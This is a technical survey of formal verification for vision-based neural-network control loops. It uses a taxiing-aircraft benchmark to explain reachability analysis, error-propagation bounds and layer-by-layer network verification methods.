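# Verifying control loops in which neural networks turn sensor data into control inputs

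## The control loop, the taxiing aircraft and what counts as a proof

Machines that drive, fly or taxi by themselves repeat a short cycle. A sensor takes a reading, software uses it to work out where the machine is, a controller chooses a steering or braking command, and the machine moves, which changes the next reading. Neural networks now do much of the processing between the reading and the command. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) note in their survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* that lane-keeping assistants and adaptive cruise control in ordinary cars work this way.

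Verification means proving, before anyone relies on the machine, that this cycle cannot drive it off the road, off the runway or into the car ahead. Testing alone cannot show that, because it only samples the possible runs. Chen and Sankaranarayanan report in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* that they have encountered systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a safety violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily. Proof is difficult too, because the networks are large and no equation describes the images that a camera might take from a given position.

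### One step of the loop

The physical system under control, such as an aircraft or a car with the equations of its motion, is the *plant*. Its *state* is the short list of numbers that describe it at a given moment: position, heading, speed. One pass round the *closed loop* turns the current state into the next:

next state = f(x, C(P(N(h(x, e)))))

The formula works from the inside outwards. The current state is x, and the environment e is everything outside the state that affects the reading, such as sunlight, rain or the aircraft's position along the runway. The sensor h turns the two into a reading, usually an image. An optional *normalising network* N alters the reading to resemble the next network's training data. *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim* (2018) describes a normalising network for a robot that had learned to grasp only in simulation. The network redrew each real camera image as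 if it came from the plain simulated scene. The *perception network* P estimates part of the state, and the *perception error* is the difference between its estimate and the true value. The controller C turns the estimate into a control input, and f, the plant's equation of motion, gives the resulting state.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) uses the same equation but groups the stages differently. The environment e can change at every step and nobody controls it, so a single state has many possible successors. For example, two aircraft at the same spot can receive different images if the light or weather differs, or if one has a temporary sensor fault.

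Engineers know every weight of N, P and C, and f is ordinary mechanics, but the sensor h is a camera pointed at the world and has no formula. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, call modelling the environment the main obstacle to verifying such loops.

Some machines have no separate P and C, and one network maps pixels straight to commands. According to Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, this design can save design effort and cut delay compared with a modular chain. But it removes an intermediate estimate that is useful in a proof. In a modular chain, an engineer can compare the estimated position with the true one and ask how large an error the controller tolerates. A designer can sometimes turn a modular chain into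 a single network. In the taxiing example below, the last layer of the perception network and the steering law are both linear, so merging them doesn't change what the aircraft does.

### The taxiing aircraft and the braking car

The running example comes from Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*. A Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, inside the flight simulator X-Plane 11, taxis at 5 metres per second along a runway at Grant County International Airport, and a camera on its right wing takes one picture a second. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, turned this set-up into a proof problem with two state variables. The crosstrack position p is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline, in metres. The heading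 error θ is the angle between the aircraft's nose and the centreline. They change according to

p ← p + v Δt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

where v is the speed, L is the distance between the front and back wheels (5 m), φ is the steering angle and Δt is a time step of 0.05 seconds. The steering law uses the network's estimates, marked with hats, because the controller never has the true values:

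φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂

When the aircraft is 10 m to one side of the centre and pointing straight ahead, the controller sets the steering angle to 7.4 degrees, back towards the centre. It updates the angle once a second and holds it in between, while the aircraft rolls 5 m.

Before an image reaches the network, the software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the picture to grey, divides it into 128 blocks and keeps the average of the 16 brightest pixels in each block. The result is 8 pixels high and 16 wide. The software then shifts all the values so that their mean is 0.5, a fixed calculation that does the job of a normalising network by making overall brightness matter less. The perception network, TinyTaxiNet, has three hidden layers with 32 ReLU units in total. (A ReLU passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.) Julian and colleagues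 kept it this small partly so that proof tools could handle it. The network steers well in ordinary conditions. In 400 simulations from starting points up to 5 m off centre and 20 degrees askew, after 20 seconds the aircraft was on average 0.29 m from the centreline and never much more than 1 m.

The runway's edges lie 10 m either side of the centreline, so every state with |p| above 10 is unsafe. The starting states usually cover the full width of the runway and heading errors of up to 10 degrees. Katz and colleagues also require the aircraft to move towards the centre and stay near it.

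TinyTaxiNet is smaller than TaxiNet, the network in an experimental taxiing system that Boeing is developing, and a proof about TinyTaxiNet does not apply to TaxiNet. Both systems divide the work in the same way. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes Boeing's as a camera on the right wing, a network that estimates the aircraft's position and heading errors, and a handwritten steering controller. But the version of TaxiNet that Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues studied in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, which is 216,000 input numbers against TinyTaxiNet's 128. On a set of 11,108 images, its estimates were off by an average of 1.185 m in position and 7.86 degrees in heading. They also used different limits from those used for TinyTaxiNet, 8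 m from the centreline and 35 degrees of heading.

Cai and colleagues introduced the second benchmark, an emergency brake, as a proof problem. Its state is the car's speed and its distance to a stationary obstacle. A network sets the braking force 20 times a second, each time using a 32-by-32-pixel frame from a simulated front camera. The car is safe if it stops before reaching the obstacle, from starting distances of up to 60 m and speeds of up to 30 m/s.

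### Safety as a set of states

To define safety exactly, an analyst chooses a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states. The *reachable set* after k steps contains every state the loop can be in at that point, from any starting state and under any sequence of environments. The system is safe over a given period if no reachable set in that period contains an unsafe state. A single sequence of images that leads the aircraft off the runway therefore violates the property, however rare that sequence is. Some tasks also require the system to reach a goal; for example, the braking car must come to a stop. The basic taxiing property only requires the aircraft to stay on the runway.

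No algorithm can compute reachable sets exactly in general. Chen and Sankaranarayanan recall a proof that this is impossible even for systems with three or more variables whose velocity is constant within each region of space but changes between regions. Verification tools therefore compute an *over-approximation*, a set that certainly contains the true reachable set and is usually larger. If the larger set stays clear of the runway edge, so does the true one, but if it crosses the edge, the analysis is inconclusive because the true set may not cross. Chen and Sankaranarayanan show both cases with two versions of an automatic insulin pump. For one version, the analysis proved that the patient's blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours. For the other, it could not establish that limit, which left open whether any patient would ever exceed it.

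A method is *sound* if it never labels an unsafe system safe. Soundness is relative to a model, and the taxiing model leaves out wind, tyre slip and changes of speed, so a sound proof about it covers none of these. Rounding errors can also matter. Akinwande and colleagues compute in finite precision and explicitly do not claim that their results are protected against such errors in the software that computes the bounds.

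A tool divides the starting states into small blocks and tries to classify each one. Katz and colleagues used a grid of 128 by 128. A block is *verified* if the over-approximation from it never touches the unsafe set. It is *falsified* if someone finds an actual run in the model that starts in the block and fails; the automated search for such runs is called *falsification*. Otherwise the block is *unresolved*, meaning the analysis has not determined whether the machine would fail. A falsified block may still contain many safe states, but Akinwande and colleagues count the whole block as unsafe so that the region they call safe contains only states proved safe.

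Katz and colleagues could class each block only as guaranteed safe or inconclusive, because their proof did not include a search for failing runs. The inconclusive blocks on the runway lay near its edges, with the aircraft pointing outwards. The researchers think an aircraft there probably lacks the time to turn back. This is plausible, but the proof does not show that the aircraft would leave the runway.

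### Why a check on one network does not settle the loop

Tools for proving facts about a single network predate these loop analyses, and most work on image networks has used them to check *local robustness*. The analyst takes one image, allows every pixel to change by up to a small amount δ, and proves that the network's output changes by less than some ε. Such a proof covers one image at one moment. As Julian and colleagues point out, it cannot establish how much disturbance the aircraft can safely tolerate, because that depends on where the aircraft is and what happens at the following steps.

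For example, in the taxiing model, suppose the network always places the aircraft 2 m too far to one side, while the heading estimate is perfect. An aircraft that starts on the centreline drifts until its estimated position is zero, and settles 2 m from the centre with 8 m to spare. Another aircraft starts 8.8 m out, on the side where the error makes it look closer to the centre, with its nose pointing 20 degrees outwards. With perfect estimates, it turns back with a few centimetres of runway left. With the same 2 m error, it steers about one and a half degrees less and goes over the edge by roughly ten centimetres.

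Experiments on aircraft with TaxiNet perception also show that the effect of a perception error depends on the aircraft's state. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) reports states in which a small perception error caused the whole system to fail, and others in which the rest of the loop apparently compensated for the error. A detector trained to recognise large perception errors therefore detected system failures poorly. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) compared the camera-driven aircraft with an ideal one that always knows its true state, and found that the camera added failures mainly near the left and right edges of the runway. An aircraft close to the edge and facing away from the centre has less of the runway in view, so its estimates get worse where it has the least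 room for error. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) computes how dangerous each possible error is in each state, and penalises a network most during training for the most dangerous errors.

Errors can also add up from step to step. Julian and colleagues used a search program to change every image by at most 2.8 per cent of the brightness range. Over 26 steps, these changes were enough to take the aircraft off the taxiway, although no single change would have. How fast such errors add up depends on the plant and the controller as well as the network.

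### The images that nobody can list

Checking robustness at every step instead of once would not be enough either, because a small change to each pixel is the wrong model of how camera images vary. If the camera turns slightly, every pixel in the image can change, as Estornell and colleagues observe. When a white edge line moves over by its own width, dark tarmac replaces bright paint, so a per-pixel limit wide enough to allow the movement must cover nearly the whole range from black to white. Such a limit also allows static or a blank frame, and no useful network could pass. A tight limit leaves out the shadows, puddles and changes of angle that a real runway will produce. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) still describes robustness to camera motion as an open problem, and offers a method for scenes that are mostly flat.

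The proof needs the set of images that the camera could take from each state. For the aircraft 3 m off centre, that set contains every picture of a runway from that position, in any light and with any pattern of skid marks, and no other pictures. Nobody can write this set down, because even at 8 by 16 pixels with 256 shades of grey there are more than 10^308 possible images, nearly all of them noise, and no known formula identifies those that show a runway. Cai and colleagues meet the same difficulty when they try to specify all images that show a car 5 metres ahead.

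Mitra and colleagues remark that it is unrealistic to define lane markings by pixel values, but simple to require that the estimated distance from the centre of the lane be within some r of the true distance. Existing tools for single networks cannot prove that this requirement holds, because it refers to the true position behind an image, and the network's input contains only the image. A proof about the whole loop therefore has to replace h with a substitute, such as a geometric model of the camera, a learned image generator or a measured limit on the perception error. The guarantee applies to the real aircraft only as far as that substitute matches what the camera and the network do on a real runway.

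## Mathematical bounds on how a perception error moves the system

The simplest way to avoid modeling the camera and its images is to assume a single limit on how far the perception network's estimate can be from the truth. A few lines of algebra then bound how far the aircraft can stray. The algebra also shows why the same perception error can be harmless in one loop and dangerous in another.

### From an image error to a steering error

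A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For example, the taxiing aircraft's steering law changes the steering angle by 0.74 degrees for every metre the estimated position changes, so its Lipschitz constant for position is 0.74 degrees per metre.

In a chain with a normalising network, each state has an ideal image, the one that the normalising network ought to produce. Suppose its actual output is never further than eN from the ideal image, and that on ideal images the perception network's estimate is never further than eP from the true value. Let LP and LC be the Lipschitz constants of the perception network and the controller. A fault of size eN in the image moves the estimate by at most LP × eN. On the ideal image the estimate could already have been wrong by eP, so the whole perception error is at most eP + LP × eN.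 The controller turns this into a control error of at most

LC × (eP + LP × eN)

An error made early in the chain is therefore multiplied by the sensitivity of every later stage. Retraining the perception network to halve eP may help little if it also doubles LP, because the normalising error's contribution then doubles.

*Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022) calculates a sum of this kind for a simulated car that follows another car by camera. A disturbance that may change every pixel by up to 2/255 of the brightness range replaces eN, because the chain has no normalising network. The paper computes the effect of this disturbance directly, without using a Lipschitz constant, and finds that it can move the estimated distance by at most 0.0568 in the simulator's units. The network's largest error on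 undisturbed images in the data set was 0.0730, so the total is at most 0.1298. A separate analysis of the car and its controller found that the car stays safe, at a distance between 0.5 and 1.9, as long as the error never exceeds 0.14.

In more than 1,000 minutes of simulation with deliberately altered images, the error stayed within 0.14. When the researchers raised the disturbance to 5/255, the error sometimes exceeded the limit, but the car stayed safe. At 10/255, about 17 per cent of the simulations reached an unsafe state.

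Of the two terms in the sum, only the 0.0568 is proved for every image in the network's input range. The 0.0730 is the largest error found in a data set. An undisturbed image with an error of 0.0832, 14 per cent larger than 0.0730, would use up the whole margin. In *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, Wang, Huang and colleagues had already proposed bounding a perception network's output and using that bound in the safety analysis of the controller.

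### From a steering error to a deviation

A control error recurs at every step, so its effects accumulate. Suppose two copies of the aircraft with perfect perception start from slightly different states, and at each step the controller shrinks the difference between them to at most r times what it was, with r below 1. Let Lu be the plant's sensitivity to its input, meaning that a control error of size D moves the next state by at most Lu × D.

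Now compare an aircraft that has perception errors with one that has none. After one step they differ by at most Lu × D. In the next step the controller shrinks that difference by the factor r, and a new error adds up to Lu × D again, which gives (1 + r) × Lu × D. The sum 1 + r + r² + … never exceeds 1/(1 − r), so the deviation never exceeds

Lu × LC × (eP + LP × eN) / (1 − r)

With r = 0.5, the errors can build up to twice the effect of a single step, and with r = 0.99, to a hundred times that effect. If r is 1 or more, the formula gives no limit. Any initial difference adds a term that shrinks by the factor r at each step.

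### The taxiing aircraft with a biased estimate

For the steering law that Katz and colleagues verified, we can calculate the effect of a constant error exactly. The aircraft settles when it is parallel to the centreline and the steering angle is zero. If the network always adds 5 degrees to the heading, the heading term contributes −0.44 × 5 = −2.2 degrees of steering even when the aircraft is parallel to the centreline. The aircraft drifts sideways until the position term cancels this, which happens 2.2/0.74 = 2.97 m from the centreline. A constant position error of 1 m makes the aircraft settle 1 m from the centreline. By the same calculation, a heading bias would have to reach 16.8 degrees to make the aircraft settle on the runway's edge.

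Errors that change over time need the equation of motion. For small angles, and with steering that adjusts continuously, the taxiing model reduces to

p″ + 0.44 p′ + 0.065 p = −0.065 w

Here p′ is the aircraft's sideways speed and p″ is its sideways acceleration. The coefficient 0.065 is 5 × 0.74 × π/180, where the last factor converts degrees to radians. The combined bias w, in metres, is the position error plus 0.44/0.74 times the heading error in degrees.

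Suppose the perception error w can vary freely between −1 m and +1 m. The most harmful pattern switches between these extremes at the moments when this adds most to the aircraft's swing. In this loop, that pattern does only about 1 per cent more harm than a constant error of 1 m, because heavy damping returns the aircraft to the centre with almost no overshoot, leaving little swing to add to. The figure falls to about 0.2 per cent when the calculation accounts for the benchmark's steering changing only once a second.

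The result depends on the controller. If the heading term in the continuous loop had a weight of 0.10 instead of 0.44, the aircraft would weave from side to side on its way back, and a well-timed error of 1 m could push it 3.3 m off. With a constant 1 m error, it would still settle 1 m off, so a test with constant errors would not reveal the difference between the two controllers.

The general formula with 1/(1 − r) is cruder than this. It needs a measure of deviation that shrinks over time, and distance from the centreline doesn't always shrink, since an aircraft on the centreline with its nose turned outwards is about to move away. A suitable combination of position and heading shrinks by a factor of 0.77 per second under once-a-second steering. With that measure, the formula allows a deviation of 2.6 m for a position error of 1 m, when the true figure is almost exactly 1 m. The bound is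 too large because the formula counts the effect of each past error at its largest possible size, as if all the effects peaked at the same moment.

### Errors that grow with the deviation

So far we have assumed that eP is the same everywhere, but a real network is usually most accurate near the path where engineers collected its training images. A vehicle that strays from that path sees unfamiliar images. *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems* (2026) treats the error of a learned component as a disturbance that depends on the feedback. The loop's behaviour determines which inputs the component receives, so a small error on the training data does not guarantee good behaviour in use.

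Suppose the perception error is at most e + L × (deviation), where e is now the error on the path, not the environment, and L is the rate at which the error grows. Let k be the loop's *gain*, the largest deviation that perception errors of size 1 can cause when the vehicle starts on the path. If D is the largest deviation during some period, the perception error in that period is at most e + L × D, and therefore

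D ≤ k × (e + L × D)

Collecting the terms in D gives

D ≤ k e / (1 − kL)

provided that kL is below 1. Otherwise the inequality puts no limit on D, because a deviation may cause an error large enough to sustain or enlarge the deviation.

For position errors in the taxiing loop, k is very nearly 1. Suppose a network's position estimate is wrong by up to 0.5 m when the aircraft is on the centreline. If this error does not grow with displacement, the aircraft stays within about 0.5 m of the centreline. If it grows by 0.5 m for each metre of displacement, the limit doubles to 1 m, and at 0.9 m per metre it is 5 m. At 1 m per metre, the error can cancel the true displacement completely. The network then estimates that the aircraft is on the centreline wherever it actually is, so the controller does not steer it back.

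### A guarantee for a camera in the loop

In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) turned this argument into a theorem about control from images, which they believe was the first guarantee of its kind for a vision-based system. The plant must be linear, with known equations. In the basic version, the state alone determines the image, so the lighting cannot change. The training data must cover the neighbourhood of the intended path, and within a radius R of each training state the perception error must change by at most L per unit of distance.

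Their proof joins two statements. If the vehicle is close to a state in the training data, its perception error is small, and if its perception error is small, it stays close to the training data. Each seems to presuppose the other, and the gain condition is what breaks the circle. Let e be the largest error on the training data, and let d be the distance that the vehicle would keep from the training states if perception were perfect. Then the vehicle stays within

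(d + k e) / (1 − kL)

of the training data. This distance must not exceed R, because nothing is known about the error beyond that radius. The requirement amounts to

k ≤ (1 − d/R) / (L + e/R)

The perception error itself is then at most (e + L d)/(1 − kL). (The theorem as printed has d in place of L d, which is a valid bound only if L is at most 1.)

An engineer can use the limit on k while designing the controller. The method of Dean and colleagues searches for the best controller that satisfies it. The limit makes tracking less accurate, since no controller can be completely unaffected by perception errors and also follow every movement of the target path.

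The researchers proved that no weaker condition is enough for one class of loops, although arguments of this sort have a reputation for excessive caution. If the gain is 1/L or more, there is a smooth perception error, with a growth rate of at most L, that stops the vehicle from settling on its target. A real network may not make this particular error, but a designer who knows only L cannot rule it out.

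The experiments used images of a blurry white circle on a black background and dashboard camera views from the driving simulator CARLA. For the driving scenes, the team tried both a small neural network, trained on about 30,000 images, and a mapping program that matches each view to stored pictures. Controllers designed with the gain condition kept the vehicle near its training data over 200 runs, while standard controllers designed without it let the vehicle drift away until perception failed. Even in the driving scenes, the vehicle was modeled as a point that could accelerate independently in two directions, so the experiments do not cover how a real car steers.

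The team also estimated the growth rate L from measurements, by sampling states around each training state and taking the steepest change in error they saw. They prove that this estimate plus a margin is an upper bound, but the margin depends on a further assumption about how smooth the error is between samples.

### Extensions to other plants and controllers

In *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, Dean and Recht (2020) explain why a low average error cannot replace a limit that holds at every state. They construct a loop whose perception is perfect throughout its working range except at one point. The error at that point carries the system out of the range, after which an unstable plant diverges. A test on random states would almost certainly miss that point, and the average error would be zero.

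They then show that sampling the working range densely gives a limit that holds everywhere, with high probability. The amount of data needed rises steeply with the number of coordinates the camera has to measure. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, halving the bound on the performance lost to perception takes 64 times as much data for two coordinates and 1,024 times as much for six.

Two papers model the error in different ways. *Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers* (2025) represents it as a bounded set of possible values, which it passes to a controller that plans ahead. In real-world experiments, this controller performed more reliably than one that makes the common assumption that errors are random and average out to zero. The paper leaves nonlinear plants to future work. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject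 to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) models the system as jumping at random between several modes and derives a sufficient condition for mean-square stability. Mean-square stability limits the average squared deviation, so a vehicle could still leave the road on a rare run.

*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to nonlinear plants. It reduces each image to a few numbers and fits a curve over the measured errors, so that the assumed error limit is higher in states where the camera's view is poor. It then chooses the route and the feedback together. In a simulated car park where something blocks part of the overhead camera's view, the planned route goes round the hidden area, because driving through it would widen the range of positions where the car might be.

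The simulated car broke a constraint in 12 of 750 runs, compared with 49 for a method that plans its route as if perception were perfect. A simulated quadrotor broke none, and a small wheeled robot completed three runs in a real office without leaving its predicted range. The theorem rules out violations when its conditions hold, so at least one condition must have failed in the car's 12 runs. One possibility is that the error exceeded its fitted limit, which Leeman and colleagues describe as most reliable near the data used to fit it.

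### The numbers that the formulas need

All these results limit the deviation by assuming a limit on the error, and the limit on the error is the harder one to establish. Nobody has a proven value of eP or eN for a camera on a real runway in every light and weather. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) note in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* that worst-case limits may require strong assumptions, and that an analysis based on a limit chosen by hand gives no formal guarantee. The error also varies with the state, since a camera image may blur at high speed, for example, so a single limit for all states is looser than necessary in some of them.

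Engineers know every weight in the network, so they can bound its sensitivity LP by multiplying the sensitivities of its layers. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found this product too large by factors ranging from 100 to more than 10^20, and that no efficient method computes the exact sensitivity for every network.

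Multiplying the sensitivities of a network's units can greatly overestimate the sensitivity of the whole network. For example, if one ReLU unit multiplies its input by 1,000 and the next multiplies the result by −1,000, the product of their sensitivities is a million. But the first unit's output is never negative, so multiplying it by −1,000 never gives a positive number. The second unit therefore always outputs zero, and the true sensitivity is zero.

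If LP is 100 times too large, the chain formula allows the normalising network only a hundredth of the error that the loop could really tolerate. Even the milder figure would usually make the bound useless, because the computed deviation would be wider than the runway.

Bounds need not be this loose. For one small network that recognises handwritten digits, Kuang and colleagues obtained a product of 26.78, against 17.88 from a much slower method. They also show that the product can remain useful if the network is designed and trained with it in mind. Computing the bound directly also helps. For networks of up to 32 neurons, Wang and colleagues got within about 13 to 40 per cent of the exact worst-case change in output. For one with 5,824 neurons, their bound was at most about three times the largest change they could find. When bounds are computed for a whole loop, the analysis adds further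 looseness that does not come from the network.

### What a normalising network cannot restore

A chain can sometimes be shown to be unsafe without any error limits. Suppose the normalising network produces the same output for images of two different states, and no single action is safe in both. If the later stages use only that output, they must produce the same action in both states, so the system is unsafe in at least one of them, however good the perception network and the controller are.

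Two aircraft on the runway can form such a pair. One is 8.8 m to the left of the centreline with its nose pointing 20 degrees outwards, and the other is its mirror image on the right. Each must turn inwards at once, so they need opposite steering. If either went straight, it would move another 1.7 m sideways within a second and cross the runway edge. Suppose that in poor light a normalising network fills in the missing markings with the most common view in its training data, a runway seen from near the centre. It then produces the same image for both aircraft, and the perception network estimates the same position for both. Since they are 17.6 m apart, the estimate must be wrong by at least 8.8 m for one of them.

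If the normalising network gives the same output for two states, that output differs from at least one of their ideal images by at least half the distance between those images. When the ideal images are far apart, this appears in the chain formula as a large eN. An output can therefore look normal and still have a large error, because eN measures its distance from the ideal image for the actual state, not from the nearest plausible image.

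Making the later network less sensitive does not solve the problem, because two states that need different actions may have ideal images that differ only slightly. The perception network's output must then change a lot in response to a small difference in the image. A network whose output is the same for every input has a sensitivity of zero but a large eP. A normalising network helps when it removes differences that do not affect which action is needed, such as overall brightness, and keeps those that do.

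The argument may not hold for a controller that remembers earlier images or has a second sensor, such as satellite positioning, because it may be able to distinguish the two aircraft even when the current pictures are identical. For a controller with memory, the argument applies only if the whole sequence of outputs has been the same. Information can also be lost before the image reaches the network, for instance in fog so thick that the camera takes the same grey picture from both places. Dean and Recht exclude this case by assuming that every camera position gives a unique image. They consider this reasonable where the surroundings have enough visible features, which a bare runway at night may not have.

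## Computed proofs over a chain of networks

A Lipschitz constant describes a whole network by one number, which is often far too large. Verification software usually computes much tighter bounds by working through the weights layer by layer. It can treat a chain of networks as one deeper network, because each network's output is the next one's input. Verification becomes harder when the chain also includes the plant and the loop repeats.

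### Bounding one network

A verifier starts from a set of inputs, usually a box that gives each input a range, and computes a set that contains every possible output. A network with two ReLU units is enough to show the main methods. It takes one input x between −1 and 1 and returns

y = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

The output is 0 until x reaches −0.5, then rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there. Its true range is therefore 0 to 1.

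*Interval arithmetic* replaces each quantity with its range. The first unit lies between 0 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the difference lies between −0.5 and 1.5. This is twice as wide as the true range, because it combines the first unit's largest value with the second's smallest, and no value of x produces both. Intervals are very fast to compute, but they discard every relation between the units.

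*Linear bound propagation* keeps part of that relation by enclosing each unit's output between two straight lines in x. If a unit's input never changes sign, its graph is a straight line and the enclosure is exact. If the sign can change, the unit is *unstable* and its graph has a bend. The upper line then joins the two ends of the graph, and the lower line passes through the bend with any slope from 0 to 1. Substituting these lines into the formula for y gives two lines that enclose y. With the best slopes, the resulting bounds on y are −0.125 and 1.125.

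The best-known method of this kind is CROWN. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes its extension α-CROWN, which uses a graphics processor to search for the best slopes. Linear bounds only approximate the shape of each unstable unit, and the resulting looseness builds up over many layers.

*Branch and bound* divides the problem when the bounds are too loose. Suppose the software must prove that y never exceeds 1.05. The linear bound of 1.125 does not prove this, but if the software splits the input range at zero, only one unit is unstable in each half, and the bounds become exact. The software can also split on a unit, handling its on and off cases separately. A further extension, β-CROWN, builds these case assumptions into the bounds. For a ReLU network, enough splitting settles any such question, but nobody can predict how long it will take.

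A *star set* keeps the full relation between inputs and outputs. It consists of a centre, a list of directions, and linear inequalities that limit how far a point may move along them. A linear layer changes only the centre and the directions. An unstable ReLU cuts the star in two, one piece for each side of the bend. For the two-unit network, this gives three straight pieces (flat, rising, flat) that match the true graph exactly. But every unstable unit can double the number of pieces, and the exact version does not work for smoothly curved functions.

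### Why exact answers are costly

Deciding whether a ReLU network meets a requirement of this kind is *NP-complete*, as Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) recall in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*. Running the network on a proposed counterexample quickly shows whether it violates the requirement, but no known algorithm can quickly find a counterexample, or rule one out, for every network.

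Verifying even a small network can be hard, because the network can encode a hard logic puzzle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark that does this with random formulas in true-or-false variables. One output reaches 1 only if the inputs satisfy the formula, and a second output turns positive if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. A formula with 100 variables and 500 clauses needs only 700 hidden units in a single layer. A verifier that was fast on all such networks would also quickly solve this whole class of puzzles, and no such solver is known.

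This describes the worst case, and many networks are much easier. In a benchmark that steers a simple car model with 500 ReLU units, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett found only 7 unstable units on their first pass. That leaves at most 128 combinations to examine instead of 2^500.

Networks can be hard to verify even when they were designed to make verification easy. Ladner and colleagues report a test of six image classifiers trained for provable robustness. The strongest competition tool, α,β-CROWN, left 2,994 of 60,000 questions unanswered after 1,000 seconds each. For one classifier, it ran out of time on 14 per cent of the questions.

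The usual compromise, as Clavière and colleagues describe it, is to over-approximate, which works for larger networks but leaves some questions unresolved.

### How a stable loop comes to look unstable

In a loop, the largest source of looseness may be the join between the network and the plant. Consider a one-variable loop with perfect perception:

x ← x − 0.5 x̂, where x̂ = x

Each step halves x. If x starts between −1 and 1, it lies between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step.

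Suppose an analyst bounds the perception and the plant separately. The first calculation correctly puts x̂ between −1 and 1. The second uses the ranges of x and x̂ but not the fact that the two are equal, so it has to allow x = 1 together with x̂ = −1, which gives 1.5. The computed width therefore grows by a factor of 1.5 at every step. After ten steps, it is about 58 times the initial width, while the true width is about a thousandth of the initial one.

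This is *dependency loss*. The result is still sound, but it makes a stable loop look unstable. The growth exists only in the analysis, whereas a sensitive controller amplifies real perception errors.

Stronger feedback makes the separate analysis less accurate. If the controller removes a fraction k of the estimated error, each step multiplies the true width by 1 − k, while the separate analysis multiplies it by 1 + k, so it cannot show that the loop settles for any k between 0 and 1. A joint analysis substitutes x for x̂ first and gets 0.5x for k = 0.5. If the estimate can be wrong by up to 0.1, the joint analysis still shows that x settles within 0.1 of zero, while the separate analysis gives a bound that grows without limit.

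Dividing the states into small blocks, or *cells*, limits the error introduced by the separate analysis. Within a cell of width h, x and x̂ can then differ by at most h, so a set that extends to distance R from zero extends to at most 0.5R + 0.5h after one step. If the analyst rounds outwards to whole cells after each step, the set shrinks until it covers two cells on each side of zero, then stays that size. Smaller cells give a tighter bound, but the number of cells rises steeply with the number of state variables. With 128 divisions per variable, two variables need 16,384 cells and four need 268 million.

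### Joining the stages

Analysing each stage separately takes little computation and lets the analyst use the most suitable tool for each, but it causes dependency loss wherever two stages meet. The alternative is to join all the networks and the plant into one large network and bound the next state directly. If the plant is linear, it becomes one more layer. The next state depends on the current state as well as the control input, so the engineer adds a *skip connection*, which copies the current state past the other layers. The engineer can also *unroll* the loop by placing several copies of the joined network end to end, so that one calculation covers several time steps.

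Chains are harder to join when one network's output determines which network runs next, as in a database system that Ladner and colleagues describe. Verification tools did not support this switch, so the benchmark's designers trained a single larger network to replace the chain. Proving a property of the larger network does not prove it for the original chain.

Clavière and colleagues studied a similar switch in a system that steers drones away from other aircraft. Each second, the system runs one of its 45 networks, chosen according to its previous command and how soon the two aircraft will be at the same height. The team analysed the motion of both aircraft together with the networks and the calculations before and after them. Aviation standards normally require a separate specification for each component, but a network's only specification is usually a set of examples. They therefore tried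 to prove that the aircraft do not collide without first proving properties of the individual networks.

Cai and colleagues compared the three approaches on the taxiing aircraft. They started from the method of Katz and colleagues, which joins the perception network to a learned image generator that replaces the camera. For each of 16,384 cells, this method first computes the range of possible steering angles. It then calculates the largest possible next heading by combining the largest current heading with the largest steering angle. This tends to overestimate the next heading, because the steering law turns the aircraft back and the largest heading therefore normally occurs with the smallest steering angle. Cai and colleagues call overestimation within one control period *one-step error*. It also arises from drawing a rectangle around a curved set, since the rectangle's corners lie outside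 the set. *Multi-step error* comes from rounding the result outwards to whole cells before the next period.

They first tried adding the aircraft's equations of motion as an extra layer and running α,β-CROWN on the result. This failed because the heading equation contains the tangent of the steering angle, which becomes infinite at 90 degrees. The tool's first rough range for that angle went past 90 degrees, so its bound on the next heading was infinite. With accurate estimates, the steering law's output never exceeds about 21 degrees in the region they analysed.

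They then switched to nnenum, a tool that computes exact star sets. A star set records how the steering angle depends on the state, so the joined analysis could carry that relation into the equations of motion. It replaced each curve in those equations with a straight line plus an allowance for the largest gap between them. From a single starting cell, the baseline reached 18 cells after one step and the joined analysis reached 13. After two steps, the baseline reached 55 cells. The joined analysis reached 40 with rounding after each step, and 25 when the researchers unrolled both steps before rounding.

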